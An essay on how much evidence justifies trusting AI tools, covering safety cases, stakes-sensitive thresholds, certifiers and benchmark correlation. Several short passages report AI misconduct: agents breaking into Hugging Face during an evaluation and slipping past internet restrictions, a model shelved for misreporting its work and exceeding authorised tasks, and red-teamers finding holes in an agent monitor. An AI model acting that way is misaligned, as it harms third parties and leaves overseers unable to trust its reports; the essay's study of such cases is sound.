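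Even careful assessments often leave out some attributes of trustworthiness. Wang, Dinh and Lin (2024), in *Trustworthiness modeling and evaluation for a nearly autonomous management and control system*, assess software that recommends actions to the operators of advanced nuclear reactors. They name six concerns that make up its trustworthiness: reliability, security, safety, resilience, privacy and explainability. They model only safety, and within safety they consider only whether recommendations are correct, assuming that they always arrive on time. They state these limits and call the study preliminary. But someone who saw only the resulting trustworthiness value, for example in a procurement table, wouldn't know that it left out five of the six concerns.

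A complete score can mislead too. A tool that gets 1 on five attributes and 0 on human control averages 0.83, higher than a tool that gets 0.8 on all six. If nurses can't overrule the first tool, the hospital shouldn't buy it, whatever its score. Mattioli and colleagues mention taking the minimum as an alternative to averaging, which would give the first tool 0 and the second 0.8. The rule about open defeaters is similar, since one serious doubt is enough to leave the main claim unsupported.

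Mattioli and colleagues recognise that a major limitation of the weighted sum is that it assumes the attributes are independent, when they often interact. They suggest replacing it with the Choquet integral, which can weight combinations of attributes as well as single ones. For instance, if data quality and robustness largely overlap, a high score on both can count for less than the sum of their weights. In 2023 they described this change as work in progress. The change would make the ranking of products fairer, but the formula would still need a number for every attribute.

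### Safety cases for the most capable models

The hospital's claim concerns one task in one department. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes safety cases for a much harder subject, the most capable general-purpose models. It argues that developers should be able to explain why these systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests such models, made safety cases a research agenda that year. Its researchers have since published a template for arguing that a model is not capable enough to cause serious harm through cyberattacks, and a sketch of an argument that a developer's controls would prevent harm even if a model tried to cause it. The first argument fails once models are capable enough to cause serious harm, so developers of more powerful models will have to rely on arguments like the second.

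Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, think this work uses the name of the safety case but too little of its method. They point out that the template on cyberattacks gives evidence for the claim that the system poses no risk of a novel attack, but no argument linking the two. This is a serious fault if evidence is supposed to remove doubts. A model might fail the test tasks because it lacks the ability or because the testers prompted it badly, and without an explicit argument, nobody has to say why the second explanation is wrong.

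They also object that these cases concentrate on the moment of deployment. Aircraft engines are safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout their development, and tests before release are only part of the argument for their safety. Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to start the safety case before training, when they can still change the data or the training method.

OpenAI has moved toward this view since July 2026, when its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier training run continues with reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for completing tasks. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI calls this "an aspirational north star" and admits it will be hard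 to make such cases as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure in more detail. A member of another team writes a dissent report, looking for gaps in the safety case and independently estimating the risk, and the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security hole, OpenAI must immediately start its plan for pausing all affected runs. This requirement is close to the rule in Assurance 2.0 that an open defeater leaves the main claim unsupported.

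The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment inside or outside the company. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. These are the company's own accounts, and how well the procedures work will depend on which doubts its staff think of and are willing to raise.

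### Doubts that nobody lists

Assessors can answer every doubt on a list and still be wrong because the list omits the important one. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) thinks OpenAI's guidelines would be a great improvement if fully implemented, but he still worries about what he calls "the enumeration pattern". He also mentions an OpenAI agent that got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions that September and queried a public chatbot. If the writers of a safety case had overlooked that gap, their case could have looked complete the day before.

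Defenders reply that people can search for doubts much harder than they usually do. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), which builds on Bloomfield and Rushby's framework, recommends writing counter-cases, in which someone makes the strongest argument they can that the system is unsafe. *CoDefeater* (2024) proposes using language models to find defeaters.

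Comparing two people's separate lists gives a rough estimate of how many doubts a search has missed. Suppose a physician lists ten doubts about the triage tool, an engineer lists eight, and four appear on both lists. The engineer found 40% of the physician's doubts. If the engineer found the same share of all doubts, the total is about 20. Together they listed 14, so about six were missed. The true total is probably higher, because both people will have thought of the obvious doubts, which makes their lists overlap more.

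Random tests also offer some protection against failures nobody has thought of. If 5% of emergencies are severe asthma attacks, a random sample of 100 emergencies will include at least one more than 99% of the time. A tool that always misses them will fail the test, even if nobody suspected a problem with asthma. But if the tool fails on a condition that affects one emergency in 10,000, the same test has only a 1% chance of including a case, so people have to think of such rare failures in advance or discover them once the tool is in use.

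*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* recommends keeping the safety case open after deployment so that assessors can investigate new threats quickly. A hospital can do this fairly well, since it can follow up patients whom the tool did not flag. This reply is weaker for a frontier model, because the first sign of an unlisted danger could be an irreversible accident.

### Cases written to reach a conclusion

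People who have to argue that a system is safe may stop looking for reasons to think it isn't. The best-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British Royal Air Force patrol aircraft. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official Nimrod Review (2009), found that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the main dangers. The people responsible for the safety case had widely assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They left more than 40% of the listed hazards open while giving the customer the impression that the work was finished.

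Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that only confirm what their writers already believe. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development, so work on it begins before there is a finished product to defend. This is a good answer for a developer, but not for the hospital, which will receive a finished tool and a case written by the company selling it. The hospital can protect itself by listing its own doubts before it reads the supplier's answers.

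The defeater method's own rule would have left the Nimrod safety claim unsupported, because so many hazards were still open. The Nimrod example is therefore also weaker evidence against the method than it first seems. The failure was that nobody with the authority to reject the safety case applied such a rule. OpenAI's dissent reports and vetoes are meant to give people that authority, although the dissenters and the executives all work for the company that wants to train the model.

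### Putting a number on confidence

In 2017, NASA researchers Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway reviewed proposed methods for calculating how confident people should be in a safety case. They found that supporters usually illustrated a method with one plausible example instead of testing it. Graydon and Holloway constructed other examples in which the methods gave implausible results.

An argument for trusting a tool can look weaker when its author explains it more carefully, even if she has discovered nothing new against the tool. If the argument depends on five independent statements and she is 95% sure of each, her confidence in the whole is 0.95^5, or 77%. If she explains the same argument more fully in ten independent statements and is again 95% sure of each, her confidence falls to 60%.

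Bloomfield and Rushby accept much of this criticism. They use probabilities to express how strongly the evidence supports the positive argument, but they deny that a single measurement can capture confidence. Under their rules, the probability attached to a claim means nothing while a defeater to it remains unresolved. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* predicts that in many situations people will simply judge that the remaining doubts are no longer significant and describe their confidence as "adequate".

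People can disagree about that judgement in a way they cannot about a zero-failure bound. Two hospitals could have the same five doubts about the triage tool and the same answers to four of them. The fifth doubt is that nurses will ignore some flags. One hospital accepts that risk because it has a senior doctor at the desk day and night, while the other rejects it because it has only one nurse on duty after midnight.

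## The view that enough depends on the stakes and on who is judging

A missed flag would do less harm at the hospital with a senior doctor at the desk, so that hospital could accept a doubt that the other could not. The adviser who recommended starting from the harm a missed emergency does, and from who is accountable for it, would say that both hospitals were right. On this view, evidence can be sufficient only for a particular use by particular people, with particular consequences if the system fails.

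Schmidt and Blatt (2026) reach this view in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* by revising computational reliabilism. They think Durán and Formanek wrongly treated reliability as a property of the computation alone and never explained how high a success rate a process needs to count as reliable.

### The robot and the police officer

Their main example is KIARA, a German research project building a rescue robot for hazards such as dirty bombs. A police officer steers the robot remotely through a suspected bomb laboratory, while AI functions recognise objects, help to open doors and map the radiation. Hundreds of developers may have contributed to these functions, and the officer cannot check their work.

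When the robot labels something "door, 100%", an inexperienced officer may take the label as certain, while someone who knows the system's limits will look again. Schmidt and Blatt conclude that the whole process should be assessed, from the robot's sensors to the officer's belief. They call the robot's own success rate "computer reliability" and that of the whole process "human-computer reliability".

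Suppose the robot labels 80 doors in clear air and gets 90% right, then labels 20 in smoke and gets half right. An officer who believes every label has 82 true beliefs out of 100, while one who uses the same software but has learned to ignore labels in smoke has 80 beliefs, of which 72, or 90%, are true.

The radiation map is more dangerous to misread. Its designers built it to detect radiation from solid objects, so it can mislead in a laboratory where the contamination is not solid. It also doesn't show alpha or beta radiation where gamma rays overlay them. An officer who doesn't know these limits may take a clean map to mean that the room is safe. Evidence about the robot is therefore incomplete without evidence about the officer's training. A hospital should likewise find out what its nurses think it means when a patient isn't flagged.

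### Why higher stakes might call for more evidence

Philosophers have two arguments for raising the threshold when more is at stake. The first comes from the *bank cases*, which Schmidt and Blatt retell. A woman drives past her bank on a Friday with a cheque to deposit, sees long queues, remembers that the bank opens on Saturdays and decides to come back then. If missing the deposit deadline would mean a small fine, it seems natural to say she knows the bank will be open. If missing it would be disastrous, she doesn't seem to know until she has checked that the hours haven't changed, even though her memory is equally good in both cases.

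*Pragmatic encroachment* is the view that whether someone knows something, or is justified in believing it, depends partly on the practical stakes. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Pragmatic Encroachment* (2026) describes a variant, moral encroachment, in which the stakes are moral, such as a person dying from an allergic reaction. The philosophers Fantl and McGrath proposed a more exact condition, that someone knows something only if the gap between her evidence and certainty makes no difference to what she should do. If a small fine is at stake, the woman should drive home whether she is 98% sure or certain. But if a disaster is at stake, she should drive home if she is certain and join the queue if she is 98% sure. At 98% she therefore doesn't know, because the gap changes what she should do.

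The second argument concerns *inductive risk*, the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. She should want more evidence that a drug contains no lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. *Pragmatic Encroachment*, a study in the University of Missouri's archive, points out that Rudner confined his argument to acceptance, which is at least sometimes voluntary, while later philosophers made similar claims about knowledge.

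In 2000, Heather Douglas extended Rudner's argument to earlier choices in research, including how to classify ambiguous data. In studies of the poison dioxin, pathologists disagreed about which slides of rat liver showed tumours. Counting the borderline slides as tumours lowers the risk of overlooking a carcinogen but raises the risk of needless regulation, so the decision to count them could reasonably depend on which error someone fears more. The triage test also has borderline answers, such as "see a doctor the same day". The stakes can therefore affect both the miss rate and the limit the hospital sets for it. A hospital that marks every borderline answer as a miss and also sets a stricter limit may be allowing for the same risk twice.

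### Whether the stakes change belief or only action

Kim (2017), in *Pragmatic encroachment in epistemology*, calls the traditional view *purism*. It holds that evidence, justification and knowledge do not depend on what anyone cares about. For a purist, the woman's fear of disaster is a reason to check the opening hours but does not affect what she knows, because her need for the bank to open does not make it less likely to open.

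Other philosophers explain the bank cases without accepting encroachment. Contextualists think that the word "know" has a more demanding meaning in a serious conversation. In *Defeating pragmatic encroachment?*, Fantl's co-author McGrath considers whether high stakes could instead defeat a person's reason for acting on what she knows while leaving the knowledge intact.

Purists have a good practical point about AI systems. If "reliable" depends on the stakes, two hospitals can agree that a tool misses 2% of emergencies, and one can call it reliable and the other unreliable. Anyone who read only their verdicts would think the hospitals had different evidence. It is clearer to report the miss rate and its uncertainty, then say separately what rate the hospital can accept and why.

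Schmidt and Blatt can accept this with little change to their position. They say that their conclusion about thresholds holds if something like pragmatic encroachment is true, and Rudner's argument supports the same advice to a hospital without that assumption. Buying a tool is an action, and purists and their opponents agree that an action requires more evidence when a mistake would do more harm.

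### Calculating the threshold

Suppose a correct result is worth B and a failure costs L, both compared with what would happen without the system. If the system fails in a proportion p of cases, the average gain per case is (1 − p)B − pL. This is positive whenever

p < B / (B + L)

A hospital might use the triage tool to decide the order of the queue, with a nurse still assessing everyone, or to send home the patients the tool does not flag. In the table, catching an emergency sooner is worth 1, and the losses are invented. The last column uses the zero-failure bound.

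| Use of the tool | Loss from a missed emergency | Highest acceptable miss rate | Emergencies without a miss needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering the queue | 19 | 5% | 59 |
| Sending unflagged patients home | 199 | 0.5% | 598 |

The supplier's 100 emergencies without a miss would be enough for the first use if they resembled the hospital's own emergencies, but far too few for the second. The calculation leaves out false alarms, which would reduce the gain.

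Demanding 95% confidence adds caution beyond L, which already includes the harm of a miss. Someone who only wants the best average result needs the expected miss rate to be below the threshold. If she starts by treating all rates as equally plausible, the expected rate after n emergencies without a miss is 1/(n + 2), so 19 are enough for the first use and 199 for the second. The 95% standard requires about three times as many, 59 and 598. A hospital may still want the extra margin, for example because the tool would be hard to withdraw once nurses depend on it.

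High stakes do not always justify demanding a nearly perfect system. Suppose the tool would replace an assessment in which nurses miss 2% of emergencies, and using it saves time worth c per emergency. If B and L now stand for the full value of catching an emergency and the full harm of missing one, the tool is an improvement whenever

p < 0.02 + c / (B + L)

With c = 0.2, the threshold is 3% if L is 19 and 2.1% if L is 199. When the stakes are higher, the saved time justifies fewer extra misses. But a tool that misses 1% is better than the nurses at any stakes, so a hospital that insisted on a 0.5% miss rate would be keeping the more dangerous method.

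### When people disagree about the costs

Nobody can look up the value of L. The hospital's finance director may think a missed emergency is 19 times as bad as an early catch is good, while a patients' representative may think it is 199 times as bad. The notion of stakes is also unclear. Baumann (2024), in *What's A(t) Stake?*, observes that philosophers have hardly analysed it, and distinguishes the stakes of events, of knowledge and of actions. For a hospital, the difference between events and actions matters most. Whether a patient is having a heart attack matters a great deal, but if a nurse will examine her within five minutes anyway, much less depends on acting on the tool's answer.

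People who disagree about how to weigh a missed emergency against an early catch can still agree about whether to use a tool. If the evidence puts the miss rate below 0.5%, both the finance director and the patients' representative should accept the tool, and if it shows a rate of 8%, both should refuse it. Their disagreement affects the decision only when the rate is between those figures. The formula can also reveal a weighting that nobody has stated. A hospital that accepts a 3% miss rate is treating a missed emergency as at most about 32 times as bad as an early catch is good, and the staff can ask whether they believe that.

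The formula doesn't determine whose losses count. The hospital keeps the money a tool saves, but patients are harmed when the tool misses a case. An average can also hide a high failure rate for one group, which is why Schmidt and Blatt want separate error rates for social groups when a police robot detects people. Whoever is accountable for the hospital's decision should answer these questions before the hospital sees the test results, so that nobody can choose a value of L that makes a favoured product pass.

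### When another test is worth its cost

A hospital should pay for another test only if at least one possible result would change its decision. Suppose the supplier offers to run the tool on 50 more emergencies. If the tool catches them all, its record will be 150 emergencies without a miss, and the upper bound on its miss rate will be about 2%. That is still four times the limit for sending patients home, so no result could change that decision. The test could change the decision about ordering the queue, because three or more misses in the 50 would push the bound back above 5%.

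The hospital can also calculate how much such a test is worth. Suppose it thinks there is one chance in five that the supplier's cases were unusually easy and that the tool would miss 10% of the hospital's own emergencies. Otherwise the tool would miss 1%. With a loss of 19 per miss, 1,000 emergencies bring a gain of 800 if the tool is good and a loss of 1,000 if it is bad. Buying immediately has an expected gain of 440:

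(4/5 × 800) − (1/5 × 1,000) = 440

The hospital could instead try the tool on 50 of its own past emergencies and buy it only if the tool misses two or fewer. It would then reject a bad tool about 89% of the time and a good one about 1% of the time. The expected gain would rise by about 169, to about 609, so the test is worth about as much as catching 169 emergencies sooner. Since the hospital already has the notes, the test would almost certainly cost less than that.

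Fantl and McGrath's condition connects this calculation to the bank cases. Under that condition, a hospital that should pay for this test doesn't yet know that the tool is good enough, because its evidence falls short of certainty by enough to affect what it should do.

### A model that OpenAI decided not to release

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in the model's predecessor. In some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back.

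The model was better by other measures. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, it had improved on "model laziness", which includes giving up when a task becomes hard. A customer who counted only completed tasks might well have preferred it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described the decision as a trade-off and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and reporting its work.

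The reliance rule helps explain why a higher completion rate might not be enough. An agent that exceeds its authority can harm people outside the task, which raises the loss from a failure. An agent that misreports its work has a fault in what Schmidt and Blatt call human-computer reliability. Even if it completes just as many tasks, it makes its user's beliefs less reliable, because she can't correct mistakes she doesn't know about.

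Holding back the new model also did not leave OpenAI's customers without a model, because the company was already selling GPT-6 Astra, which it describes as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. OpenAI had set different conditions for different users of GPT-6 Astra, planning to make the model widely available but to open its most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a group of testers first.

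Outsiders can't tell how OpenAI weighed the results. Jain told the Wall Street Journal that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the newspaper did not say which ones. Outsiders also don't know how much worse the model did or what standard it had to meet. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the company will look for the cause and keep refining the model. If it later releases a new version, customers will have to take its word that the problem is gone, unless someone they trust has seen the results.

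### What certifiers need to see

Schmidt and Blatt think that most people have to rely on certifiers, institutions that assess systems against recognised standards while communities of experts watch over them. A police officer, her commander and the people living near a bomb laboratory usually can't judge the robot themselves. Its certifier would have to assess the radiation map, the officer's training and how the two work together, and could use something like a clinical trial. Schmidt and Blatt think trusting certifiers is usually reasonable in liberal democracies, because free speech lets others expose misconduct.

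A certifier can do this only with what Schmidt and Blatt call the *construction model* of the system. It lists the system's main elements, how they interact, the problems its developers foresee in particular uses and what the developers have done about them. Schmidt and Blatt therefore reject the idea that computational reliabilism can avoid transparency altogether. Someone the officer relies on needs to know enough about how the robot works to see where errors could come from, though she doesn't need to understand this herself.

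Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* makes part of this compulsory by requiring an annual independent audit from 2028 for companies with revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 operations. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that California and New York have no such requirement. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, but may forbid copying and require the auditor to review them at its premises. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

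This is good access for a narrow purpose. The auditor assesses the developer's internal controls and reports whether the developer has complied with the law, which includes following its own published framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law does not require the auditor to judge whether the thresholds in that framework are strict enough, so a developer could set lenient thresholds, follow them and pass. A hospital would also learn nothing from the audit about a triage tool, even one built on an audited model.

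Six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the companies pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. It adds that outside evaluators have less power than the companies and may have conflicts of interest. Both the evaluators NPR interviewed and the companies said that the science of evaluation is far from able to ensure that AI systems always behave as people intend.

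Anthropic and OpenAI have separately promised to accept *embedded evaluators*, outside researchers who work inside the company with access like an employee's. In October 2026, Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* described the most extensive arrangement so far. Six METR staff have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. METR can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture, so it won't see all the main elements of the system that Schmidt and Blatt's construction model would include.

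SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, is in the lowest of three tiers, where evaluators need the company's approval to publish. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for its work, although the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. The voluntary pledges don't exclude a partner like Accenture, though Illinois's ban on financial interests might.

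OpenAI's arrangements are less advanced. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that the company was still finalising contracts with outside assessors in October. It had also dismissed three employees, two of whom believe they were fired because of how they communicated with evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says the three broke its rules on sensitive information. Either way, evaluators learn less if staff are afraid to talk to them.

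### When the certifier sees the same thin evidence

A certificate is a secondary cue, so its value depends on what the certifier has seen, and two certificates that look identical may differ in value. Suppose a buyer thinks a tool is equally likely to be good or bad. One certifier reads the supplier's summary and approves 95% of good tools and 80% of bad ones. Its approval raises the probability that the tool is good from 50% to 54%. Another certifier runs its own tests and approves 95% of good tools but only 10% of bad ones, so its approval raises the probability to 90%.

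Even an expert reviewer can be closer to the first certifier than readers assume. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that the Anthropic report it examines relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal test suites and a survey about model use. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with Anthropic.

Defenders of certification can answer that access makes a difference. METR's *Updates* report that one METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to defeat the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. They found several new vulnerabilities that nobody could have found by reading OpenAI's reports. But this gives a buyer reason to trust only those evaluators who can test a system themselves.

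The hospital can find out which kind of certificate it has been offered by asking whether the certifier tested the tool or read about it, who paid, whether nurses took part, and whether the certifier approved the tool for ordering a queue or for sending people home. It can also ask how many tools the certifier has turned down. If the certifier has turned down none, either every supplier has submitted a good tool or the certificate is very easy to get.

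## Whether different kinds of evidence add more than further tests of one kind

A hospital with money for one more piece of evidence may have to choose between an independent certificate and a longer test of the tool. On the statistical view, it should test the tool on more emergencies, because each one the tool catches lowers the upper bound on its miss rate. Durán and his co-authors would recommend a kind of indicator that the hospital doesn't have yet.

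Philosophers call the idea behind Durán's advice the *variety-of-evidence thesis*. Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, state it as the claim that, other things being equal, a more diverse set of evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly. Evidence can be diverse in two ways, and a buyer can have either without the other. Reports may come from sources that would go wrong for different reasons, such as two laboratories with no staff, cases or methods in common. Reports may also concern different consequences of the hypothesis. If the triage tool is reliable, for example, it should catch most emergencies in old intake notes and give the same answer when someone rewords a note.

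### Why variety usually helps

Suppose reliable tools pass a test 80% of the time and unreliable tools pass it 20% of the time. If a buyer starts with even odds that a tool is reliable and the tool passes, the odds rise by a factor of 0.8/0.2, to 4 to 1, a probability of 0.80. If the tool also passes a second, equally good test whose errors are independent of the first test's, the odds rise to 16 to 1 and the probability to 0.94.

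If the laboratory running the second test copies the earlier result half the time, then after a first pass a reliable tool passes again with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, and an unreliable one with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. The second pass multiplies the odds that the tool is reliable by only 1.5, which raises the probability to 0.86. The buyer would need four such passes to learn more than she does from a single independent one.

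A failure on the second test, by contrast, proves that the laboratory didn't copy, so it counts in full and brings the probability back to 0.50. But an unreliable tool fails the half-copied test only 40% of the time, compared with 80% for an independent test.

The thesis applies when other things are equal, which is seldom true for a buyer. Passing an independent test that reliable tools pass 60% of the time and unreliable ones 40% also multiplies the odds that a tool is reliable by 1.5, so a weak test of a new kind may add no more than a good test that is half redundant. A coin toss is independent of every other test but provides no evidence of reliability.

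### What ten similar tests are worth

A similar calculation applies to scores. Suppose that n tests each estimate a tool's accuracy, that their errors are equally large, and that any two errors have a correlation of ρ. If the errors were independent, averaging the tests would divide the variance of the error by n. With correlated errors, the variance of the average is (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n times that of a single test. The n tests therefore carry as much information as this number of independent ones:

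n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten tests whose results have a correlation of 0.6 with one another provide about as much information as 1.6 independent tests. A hundred provide as much as 1.66, and the limit for any number of tests is 1/0.6, or about 1.67. Ten good scores would still impress most buyers far more than two, because of the illusion of validity, in which consistent evidence raises people's confidence even when it is redundant.

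The formula also applies to the cases within one test, where even a slight correlation matters. Suppose the errors on any two emergencies have a correlation of 0.01, perhaps because the same physician marked them all. A test on 100 emergencies then provides as much information as about 50 independent cases. Testing 10,000 emergencies provides as much as 99 independent cases, so a hundredfold increase in testing only roughly doubles the information.

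### When one source is better than two

The thesis that different kinds of evidence add more than further tests of one kind has exceptions. The philosophers Hartmann and Bovens (2001) found that a hypothesis can receive more confirmation from one instrument than from several independent ones. They set out their model at length in a 2003 book.

A simplified version of their model shows how. Suppose a buyer thinks a laboratory has a 20% chance of being competent and always right. Otherwise, each of its tests has a 10% chance of passing a tool, regardless of quality. If the buyer starts with even odds and one laboratory passes the tool twice, the probability that the tool is good rises to 0.96. If two such laboratories each pass it once, it rises to only 0.92.

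This is because repeating a test gives evidence about the laboratory as well as the tool. A laboratory that gives random verdicts would pass the same tool twice only 1% of the time, so after two passes from one laboratory, the buyer can be 93% sure that it is competent. If the two passes come from different laboratories, she can be only 66% sure that each is competent.

Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objected to treating unreliable sources as random. A bad laboratory is often biased, and a biased laboratory that wrongly passes a tool once will do so again. If the incompetent laboratories in the example are biased, with one in ten passing everything and the rest failing everything, a second pass from the same laboratory leaves the probability at 0.78. Passes from two different laboratories still raise it to 0.92, so the variety-of-evidence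 thesis holds again.

Claveau's assumption is more realistic for most tests of AI systems. If a test contains only textbook emergencies, or the supplier counts "see a doctor the same day" as correct, the result will be too favourable every time. Bovens and Hartmann's model fits better when people mark answers carelessly. A hospital that suspects a physician of guessing can learn a lot by giving her the same answers to mark again, without telling her she has seen them before.

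Claveau also found new exceptions when sources are partly independent. But these occur only when each source is at least 82% likely to be unreliable, and a buyer who distrusts a source that much should probably ignore it.

### Two hard tests from one laboratory

In later work, Claveau and Grenier found exceptions that involve much better sources. In one example, the source has a 75% chance of being reliable, an 8% chance of being biased so that it always gives a positive report, and a 17% chance of being biased so that it always gives a negative one. The consequence it reports on is rare, holding 33% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 1% if it is false.

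The equivalent for AI tools is a fairly trustworthy laboratory with a hard test that only a third of good tools pass, and hardly any bad ones. One pass raises the probability that the tool is good from 0.5 to 0.79. The table gives the probability after two passes. The first row is Claveau and Grenier's example, and the second applies their formulas to the same numbers.

| | Same test again | A different, equally hard test |
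|---|---|---|
| Same laboratory | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Another laboratory | 0.94 | 0.93 |

If one laboratory reports that the tool has passed two different hard tests, the buyer should be less confident in the tool than she was after the first pass. Even a good tool passes both only about 11% of the time, so the two passes make it more likely that the laboratory passes everything. The probability of that rises from 8% to 39% after the first pass and to 67% after the second. If the laboratory repeats the same test instead, the second result is bound to match the first, so it should not change her confidence.

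Nearly all the benefit of varied evidence comes from having a different laboratory run the tests. A supplier who responds to doubts about its test by publishing good results on several harder ones gains little of that benefit, because it has varied the tests and not the laboratory.

Claveau and Grenier also derived the exact condition. Let p and q be the probabilities that a good and a bad tool deserve to pass, r the probability that the source is reliable, and α the probability that an unreliable source is biased in the tool's favour. With a single source, two different tests confirm more than one repeated test if and only if

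rpq + α(1 − r)(p + q − 1) > 0

This is always true if p + q is at least 1, as with the 80% and 20% in the first example. Exceptions can occur only when a test is better at rejecting bad tools than at recognising good ones. Claveau and Grenier cite a review that found that such tests are the more common kind in medical screening.

The exceptions cover 28% of the possible combinations of p, q, r and α when the source is shared, and 18% when the sources are independent. These shares don't measure how often the thesis fails in practice, because some combinations are much more likely than others. Claveau and Grenier conclude that the thesis is a rule of thumb with exceptions. In their model, replacing a fully shared source with fully independent ones always increases the support, but making the sources only slightly more independent sometimes reduces it.

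Osimani and Landes, in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, describe another exception. In their model, a reliable source still makes random errors, and a biased source is lenient but doesn't pass everything. Suppose an ordinary evaluator passes 80% of good tools and 5% of bad ones, while a lenient one passes every good tool and 6% of bad ones. A pass from the lenient evaluator is slightly better evidence, since 100/6 is more than 80/5. If the buyer can't tell which kind an evaluator is and thinks both equally likely, two passes from one evaluator bring the odds to 269 to 1, while one pass from each of two evaluators brings them to 268 to 1. That difference is too small to matter to a buyer.

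Osimani and Landes conclude that the value of evidence always depends on assumptions about how it came about. The models give different results because they rest on different assumptions about how an unreliable source behaves. Before asking for a second indicator, a hospital should therefore work out how the first would have gone wrong if the tool were bad.

### What AI benchmarks have in common

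Developers usually present a new model with a long table of scores on *benchmarks*, standard sets of tasks in subjects such as maths, coding and science. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, notes in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* that Google released its Gemini 3 model with results on nineteen benchmarks. Epoch AI asked how much such benchmarks differ in what they measure.

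It used principal component analysis, which looks for the few weighted sums of scores that account for most of the differences between models. One sum, in which every benchmark has a positive weight, accounted for about half the variance. A second, which was borderline significant, was higher for models that are good at long computer tasks but worse at vision and advanced maths. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. The remaining variance was consistent with noise.

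*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses this regularity to place models' capabilities and benchmarks' difficulties on one scale, and Epoch AI uses the same approach for its Capabilities Index. If a single number predicts most scores fairly well, an extra benchmark mainly reduces the noise in that number, much as further trials of the same kind would, even if the benchmark covers a new subject.

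According to the *ADELE technical blog*, one 2023 study found three factors behind language models' scores (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while another that year found only one. The blog attributes the conflict partly to the choice of tests, which may not be diverse enough to show all of the models' abilities. A study that includes only similar benchmarks will find one factor even if others exist.

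Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Testing a model on a different subject therefore adds some new information, but not much.

The formula for correlated tests needs the correlation between the tests' errors, so it would be a mistake to use Epoch AI's 0.73, which is the correlation between their scores. Two accurate thermometers agree from room to room because the rooms differ in temperature, but their errors may still be independent. Similarly, a 2025 model beats a 2019 model on almost any benchmark because it is better. Epoch AI warns that a wide range of release dates raises the correlations, so a hospital comparing three tools from the same year can't assume that the benchmarks would agree about them.

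Epoch AI suggests two explanations for the common factor. There may be one underlying ability, so that any real improvement helps with every task, or there may be many separate abilities that developers improve at the same time because customers want them all. A model's maths score is some evidence of how well it will read intake notes if there is one ability, but if there are many, the score is little evidence about tasks the developer neglected, and the hospital needs evidence about triage itself. Epoch AI sees the Claude pattern as weak evidence for separate abilities, since Anthropic concentrated on coding and its models were not exceptional at advanced maths.

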